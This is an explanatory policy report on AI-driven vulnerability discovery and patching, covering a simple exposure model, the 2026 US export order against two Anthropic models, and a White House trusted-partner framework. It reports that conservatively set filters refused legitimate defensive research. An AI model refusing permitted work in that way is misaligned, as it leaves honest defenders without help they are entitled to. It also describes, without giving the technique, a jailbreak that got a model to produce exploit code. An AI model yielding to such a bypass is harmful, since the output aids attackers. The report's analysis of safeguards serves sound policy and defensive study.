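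Companies seem to patch much faster when they own the code. Claude Security scans a company's own software and suggests fixes. In three weeks, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using an ordinary public model. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own program, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

AI's effect on the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending, may change over time. AI has made it easier to find flaws, which an attacker can exploit at once. The defender still has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything and get everyone to install it. Industry groups quoted by CyberScoop concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the upper hand later, as developers use the same models to catch flaws before they release a program.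 This seems right for new software, but older equipment that nobody updates will stay vulnerable.

### How much protection a head start buys

A simple model helps to show what a lead is worth. Suppose that the share of systems still exposed to a flaw falls exponentially, with a time constant of τ months. If attackers get the capability L months after defenders do, the share of systems that defenders have protected by then is

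1 − e^(−L/τ).

With a time constant of six months, defenders repair about 39% of systems during a three-month lead and about 74% during an eight-month lead. The table also shows results for a faster and a slower rate of repair.

| Lead | Time constant of 3 months | Time constant of 6 months | Time constant of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 8 months | 93% | 74% | 49% |
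| 12 months | 98% | 86% | 63% |

Only the ratio of L to τ matters, so repairing systems twice as fast protects as many of them as doubling the lead. This matters for policy because a developer has limited influence over the lead. It can delay its own releases and guard its weights, but it can't stop a competitor from publishing a similar model. Money and staff can speed up repairs regardless of what competitors do.

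The numbers are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from several sources. Ee and Kraprayoon say open-weight models have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. A lead of that length, counted from the Glasswing launch, would end on December 7, 2026. Anthropic's forecast, made in June, of 6 to 12 months would put the end between December 2026 and June 2027. A better figure would measure how long a particular kind of attacker takes to get a model that can exploit the flaws in question.

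The time constant is harder to estimate. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, but that average must exclude flaws that are still unpatched. If 421 of 1,596 reports led to a patch in the three and a half months between late May and early September, the time constant for writing patches alone would be about a year. This estimate is rough because both numbers have the problems already described. It also leaves out installation. Estimating that would require data on the share of hospitals, utilities and home users running the repaired version each month.

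Defenders don't find every flaw on the first day, either. If they find flaws at a steady rate throughout an eight-month lead, the average flaw gets only four months of protection time. With a time constant of six months, average coverage is then

1 − (6/8) × (1 − e^(−8/6)) ≈ 45%,

well below the 74% for a flaw found at the start. Reporting delays cost time in the same way. If a flaw waits three months before anyone writes a patch, an eight-month lead leaves five months for installation and covers about 57%.

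The model also overstates the benefit of a head start because it assumes that attackers learn nothing until the lead ends. Once a patch is published, they can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, often with a publicly available AI model. Restricting the strongest AI model therefore protects defenders while they look for flaws and write patches, but it protects them less during installation, which is the longest stage for many organisations.

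In one example, the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The work was part of an OpenAI programme to help open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, maintainers, researchers and security companies then spent about two months responding to the flaw and preparing protections before announcing it. Another company, Wiz, had found the flaw independently. If two friendly teams could find it at about the same time, a hostile one might have too, so the defenders' lead may have been very short.

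More than 1,650 of Anthropic's findings, about 4%, are now marked as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaws first. When the other finder is a defender, the only harm is wasted effort. But the duplicates mean that Anthropic's model was not the only way to find those flaws.

### Organisations that can't use the tools

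An average hides large differences between organisations. Suppose 80% of systems belong to organisations that patch with a time constant of three months and 20% to organisations with a time constant of two years. After eight months, defenders have protected 80% of all systems, but 72% of the slow group's systems are still exposed, and attackers can concentrate on them.

Ee and Kraprayoon call the slow group "trailing-edge organizations", such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. They hold sensitive data or run essential services, but spend too little on security and compete for staff with better-paying employers such as banks. Many avoided attacks because too few skilled attackers existed to target them. AI can remove that protection by making attacks easier. Access to a model is little help to a water utility that has nobody to read the results and can't shut down its pumps to install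 a patch.

Both companies have responded to this problem. Anthropic now lets security companies apply to use Claude on their customers' behalf, so a hospital can benefit without running the model itself. Each service needs separate approval, and customers may not give the model instructions. OpenAI's $1 billion is aimed at water systems, the electric grid, local government, small banks and non-profit organisations. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time they need.

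However, the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants recipients to use it within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security also consists of credits. Credits cost an AI developer less than their face value and can turn recipients into customers. Recipients often lack engineers to install patches, and credits can't pay for them, although OpenAI includes some training and support.

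### Who gets left out

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies. Ee and Kraprayoon object that many of the systems on which the internet depends are outside the United States, and that allies need engineers and adapted tools as well as access. The June expansion and OpenAI's plan to extend its subsidies to partner countries partly address these objections. But the American order that cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 later that month showed that foreign partners could suddenly lose access.

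Organisations outside the programmes also benefit from some of the work. When a Glasswing partner patches the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, anyone can install the new version, including companies in China that Anthropic refuses to serve. In this respect, differential access is less exclusive than a national lead, because it restricts the tool but not most of the patches. Software that only one country or company uses does not benefit from these shared patches.

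Open-source maintainers complain instead that the programmes give many of them more reports than they can handle. In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, which sends model-written reports without human review to projects that choose to receive them (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Reports arrive sooner, but maintainers have to check them. By VulnCheck's November count, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, but this is far worse than the 94% accuracy that Anthropic's ledger gives for findings people have checked, so the human review was evidently useful.

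Safeguards also hinder honest defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to analyse the July attack on it. A researcher who has to reproduce a known flaw to repair it, for example, may send a request that looks just like an attacker's, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's head of product management for research admitted that the company had set Fable 5's filters conservatively at launch and that they would block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Even approved users in the October tiers may still have permitted requests refused.

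The companies respond by refusing verified users less often. This helps a bank with a compliance department more than a two-person firm. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. These requirements are reasonable for someone who wants help writing exploits. But high demand has pushed reviews past the two-week target, and a defender in the middle of an attack can't wait that long.

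The companies also gain considerable power over the security industry. Axios reports that by June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with access can sell a better product than one without it, and Anthropic could favour its own customers without outsiders knowing. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over this kind of work. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, which made Anthropic's claims hard to check, but the company relaxed that rule in May (ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*).

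### From managing access to promoting it

Ee and Kraprayoon defend the temporary restrictions but think governments and companies are wasting the time the restrictions give them. They compare restricted access to a lockdown in a pandemic, which helps only if someone is making and distributing a vaccine in the meantime. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

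They want governments to decide which defenders need help most urgently, beginning with energy, water, transport and communications, and with the software and equipment that many sectors share. National laboratories could provide simulated control systems for testing AI tools without endangering real systems. Engineers would then install the tools inside the weakest organisations, which can't do it alone. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch security flaws in hospitals, with a simulated hospital to test them in.

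Without outside help, security vendors probably won't build products for organisations that lag in cyber defence, such as hospitals, because these customers have little money and unusual equipment. Governments could change that by promising to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give vendors a market before hospitals could afford the tools themselves.

Promotion also carries risks, because more users mean more accounts that criminals can steal or obtain under a false name. Tools that return only a patch or an alert reduce that danger, so a developer can distribute them much more widely than it can offer direct access to the model. But automatic repairs can also do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, now a Glasswing partner, disrupted airports around the world. If a hospital lets software change its systems without testing, the change may fix a flaw but force a ward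 to close. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want people to keep control of critical decisions until the tools have proved reliable. Keeping people in control limits how much AI can shorten the time constant in the places where it is longest.

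## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had mostly decided for itself which organisations to trust with its strongest models. In June 2026 the US government overrode it. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreigner use either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days.

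### From release to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with cybersecurity filters, to the public and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

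Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). On June 12 officials telephoned Anthropic, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

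The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. The order therefore barred, for example, a German engineer on a temporary visa in Ohio. Because it also covered exports to every destination, it may have barred an American in Berlin too. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but doesn't show their citizenship. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers and leaving its older models available.

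That limited the damage, and so did the timing. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have relied on it heavily. The same order would do much more harm if businesses had been using the model for a year.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Tech Policy Press notes that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

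| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government cared more about who was using the model than about how well its filters worked. But foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad.

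### How serious the flaw was

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials similarly said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

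Anthropic described something much smaller. It said the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, foreign intelligence services didn't need Fable 5 to do what the Amazon researchers did.

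These tests are good evidence about what Amazon found but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have done. A technique that produces an easy exploit in a demonstration might produce a dangerous one against a harder target, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says this technique could not, because it unlocked only routine defensive work that the filters blocked as a precaution. The company had a large commercial interest in that conclusion because it had confidentially filed to go public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts from outside Anthropic supported it in an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

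Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, it is difficult to see why the original version was too dangerous for any foreigner to use, although strong safeguards can still have one serious hole.

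The two sides had no common scale for this argument. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. In June the two sides disagreed mainly about the added capability, which an independent laboratory could have tested by giving the same tasks to other models.

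### Whether it was retaliation

Some observers suspected the flaw was a pretext for the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

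Two courts have disagreed about the earlier supply-chain dispute, though neither ruling was about the export order. In August a federal judge in California called the supply-chain designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing security concerns to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

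There is also evidence against retaliation. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and on June 26 OpenAI limited one of its releases at the government's request. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act on a genuine concern.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under American export law, a company usually checks its product and the destination against published rules and lists to see whether it needs a licence. With an "is-informed" letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the government has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking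 equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.
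- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The military-intelligence provision fits poorly with an order that applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. On the emerging-technology provision, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act sets out for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)). Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

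The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code. Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use a model over a network counts as a release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives good reasons to think that access is not an export. Users of Fable 5 see only its answers, never its weights, design or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls and were still on the agency's website in June. The Remote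 Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would also be largely unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

The government's best argument is that the model's answers, rather than the model itself, can be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explains to someone abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, that information has clearly crossed a border. Rozenshtein considers this reading arguable and thinks the government could defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters can't reliably stop such answers. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing before the letter became public.

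The government could also point to distillation, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a model one.

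Neither argument justifies what Lutnick ordered. Each might support a control on specific dangerous answers or on bulk querying, but his letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that the models helped to make. A control on weights would have been easier to justify. BIS had already created a classification for them, 4E091, in a rule that it then stopped enforcing. But customers never receive the weights, so that control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that it could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

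BIS wrote its November 2026 rule on rented chips more cautiously, controlling the supply of chips rather than their rental. That choice fits the view that existing law doesn't cover remote use, though the agency may have had other reasons.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion said in its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to throw out the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it.

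Legion argues that no statute gives the Commerce Department this power. It cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to act on matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. The government did not invoke those powers in June, so this argument would mainly keep the government from using them later.

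Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. The government can argue that the case is moot because no order remains to strike down. Legion can reply that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Unless a judge accepts that reply or Congress changes the law, the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

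### How allies responded

President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Even the members of the European Parliament most favourable to technology companies called it a wake-up call, according to CEPA.

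Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but that nobody should see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support him on intent, since the letter did not single out Europeans, and Americans lost access too. But losing a model does a hospital or bank the same harm even if the government was aiming at someone else. Macron's warning requires only that Washington have the power to cut Europe off, whatever it intended in June.

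Most of the plans for independence were older than the order. The Commission had announced its Technological Sovereignty Package shortly before it, with an open-source strategy and a proposed law to build up European computing infrastructure. In Britain, a coalition that included the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what it called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. The order gave supporters of these projects a vivid example. Extra money or faster schedules after June would be evidence of a real reaction.

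Poorer countries were also turning towards open-weight models before the June order. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February, and Singapore's national programme already built on Alibaba's Qwen. RUSI expects restrictions like the June order to push more governments that way. Chinese companies gain from this shift. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

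Washington responded to its allies at the G7 summit in France that month, where Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" early access to the newest models. CEPA warns that allies would then compete for places on a list that Washington could change at will. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the June order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Lutnick made the offer while his department was still blocking access that allies had already paid for, which probably weakened his case.

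### What a middle power can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is credibly on course to train frontier models independently. They cite the European Union, which wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Five would have about 500,000 in total, fewer than the 550,000 that one American company, SpaceX's AI division, already has at its Colossus 2 site. The European centres would also depend on imported chips, so Washington could still restrict them.

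Britain is a useful case because it has strong researchers and good security agencies but no frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) in a year, and the government aims for a twentyfold increase by 2030. If that is measured from the same 2 exaFLOPS, only about one more doubling remains, while the cost of a frontier training run has been multiplying by about 3.5 each year. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, at most a twenty-fifth of what a frontier training cluster uses.

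Running a model is much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish the two and list what a country without frontier developers could realistically buy.

| What a country can buy | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
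| Legal control of its data and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Companies neglecting small markets |
| Experts to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what it has |

Of these, only the computers, with experts to run them, would have helped in June. The first row looks affordable even for a large model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, its open-weight model from July. At roughly $30,000 each, the price of an H200, those chips would cost about $1.9 million. Even if the building, power and networking doubled that, $100 million would pay for about 26 such systems. The number of officials and engineers these systems could serve would depend on how heavily each person used the model.

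A domestic system helps only if it is ready when a foreign supplier cuts off access. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping copies of the weights in the country, because a government could close a download site as easily as a developer's service. They also want operators to practise switching to the fallback and to write notice periods into their contracts. Buyers should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. In practice, those countries are the United States and China, and few American allies would trust a Chinese company to host sensitive government work. They could run a Chinese open-weight model themselves, but China could stop publishing its best models.

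There is a reasonable case for spending less on this. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Washington has a strong interest in keeping those customers. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried, and that the June order overrode the commercial interest. But they also advise governments not to let AI strategy crowd out basic security. Most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, so fixing those almost certainly buys more protection per pound today than training a model does.

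Fallback capacity passes that test better than a national frontier model. It costs a small fraction as much and also protects against a supplier's bankruptcy, a price rise or a technical failure. The United States has adopted a similar policy for itself. A presidential memorandum of June 5, a week before the order, directed American national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

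### What the order achieved

The administration could point to results. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments in Lutnick's final letter: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company separately offered the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. Kessler told Congress that any developer unwilling to cooperate voluntarily now knows that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

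The order did much less to give Americans an advantage. Between June 12 and June 26, American customers had no more access to the two models than foreigners did. Access differed only in the last four days, when approved American organisations had Mythos 5 back and foreign ones did not. Anyone abroad could also still use the other models that had reproduced Amazon's results. The order shows that a government can withdraw a closed model completely and still fail badly to separate trusted users from untrusted ones.

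Anthropic admits that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so honest users are still somewhat affected. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

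Rasser thinks such unpredictability pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese models, and wants Congress to create an independent agency with a range of responses. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and closer monitoring, while an acute threat could justify an emergency order. The agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and publish its reasons within 30 days. That seems clearly better than a private letter, though the agency would need far more than CAISI's roughly 30 staff to do it well.

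The government may not have needed an order, depending on what happened in the hours before the letter. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. If Sacks is right, the order forced a fix that persuasion had failed to get, but if Anthropic's side is right, a few more days of talks might have produced the same filter without cutting off anyone's access. The four House members asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond.

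## The White House list of trusted partners

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way to control access. It invites AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release and to work with officials to choose the first outside users. Taking part is voluntary, but within weeks officials were reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

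### What the order provides

The process starts with a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. Under the order published in the Federal Register, several agencies had 60 days to develop the benchmarks and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it a significant choice to let an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Only cyber capabilities count toward the threshold, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order.

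The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. Press reports often described the 30 days as coming before *public* release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long partners may have a model to themselves, so a developer and the government might agree never to release it more widely.

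Developers "collaborate" with the government to select the partners. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or list any criteria, but it does state that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The best clue in the text to who should benefit is a separate section directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

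Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, which protects developers, at least formally. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company left off the list can't rely on the order in a lawsuit.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House started asking for lists of approved partners before the framework existed. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

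Officials had already tried to influence access to a model after its launch. In the spring they opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. They cited national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The concern about computing power was unrelated to whether the organisations were trustworthy. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June.

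OpenAI confirmed the request about GPT-5.6 on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. About 20 companies got the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's public announcement said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Merely sharing the names would have left the choice with OpenAI. The memo is probably more accurate, because it matches what Axios' source had said the day before.

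Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, replies that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but the timing supports its point. No law compelled OpenAI to agree, but the government had shown two weeks earlier how it could treat a developer it was unhappy with. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

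On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day (AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). The restriction had lasted 13 days.

Even a short delay can be expensive. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that developers have only a few months to earn good margins on a frontier model before competitors catch up. If that period equals the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in the British cyber tests of July, the 13-day delay took up 6 to 11% of it, and a full 30-day wait would take up 14 to 25%. OpenAI's actual loss was smaller because the 20 partners could already use the model. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean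 Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a stake in keeping reviews short.

### Gold Eagle

The order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Open-source software providers also take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

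Gold Eagle is meant to coordinate who scans which software, check the flaws found, and decide which repairs come first. Anthropic's ledger already contains many duplicates, so coordination could save a lot of work. Officials said that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would do some of the scanning, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

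If Gold Eagle works, the list of partners will matter less, because a rural water utility that will never qualify for early access to a model could still install a patch that the model helped to write. But a central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for spies. The NSA, which the order gives an advisory role in the clearinghouse, also has a conflict of interest, because unrepaired flaws can help it gather intelligence abroad. Publishing how long each flaw goes unpatched would let outsiders check whether the clearinghouse puts defence first.

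### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The order classified the benchmarks but not the framework. The official said the framework's unclassified status didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

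Officials went through the framework with selected companies on August 4. Three unnamed sources told Axios there was no plan to publish it, and the White House declined to comment (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) quotes some of them.

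| Part of the process | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a covered model | Classified, with the NSA director deciding | Published order |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other partners | Published order |
| Models included | Closed, "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk | Unnamed sources |
| Meaning of those terms | No clear definition | Unnamed sources |
| When to submit a model | As close to public release as possible | Unnamed sources |
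| Developer's own staff | Limited access during the review, with detailed logs | Unnamed sources |
| Who qualifies as a partner | No published criteria | Silence of the order |

A model nearly ready for release is the right one to test, because its abilities and safeguards are close to what customers will get. But a late review leaves little time to fix a serious problem without postponing the launch. Testing an earlier version would give the developer more warning, though officials might have to repeat some tests.

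The reported limits on a developer's own staff could matter more than they seem to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observes that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. A developer can use such a model to help build the next one, or run it as an agent, before any outsider has tested it. Restricting internal use for a month would reduce a real risk but also slow the company's research.

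The framework exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Axios' sources said the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Nolan notes that the exemption therefore includes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American process could hardly have covered them anyway, since Alibaba or DeepSeek would have had no reason to submit a model to the NSA.

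American companies that publish their weights are unsure whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a month's delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models with government approval. Nolan reports that even companies working with open weights don't know whether they could volunteer a model for review.

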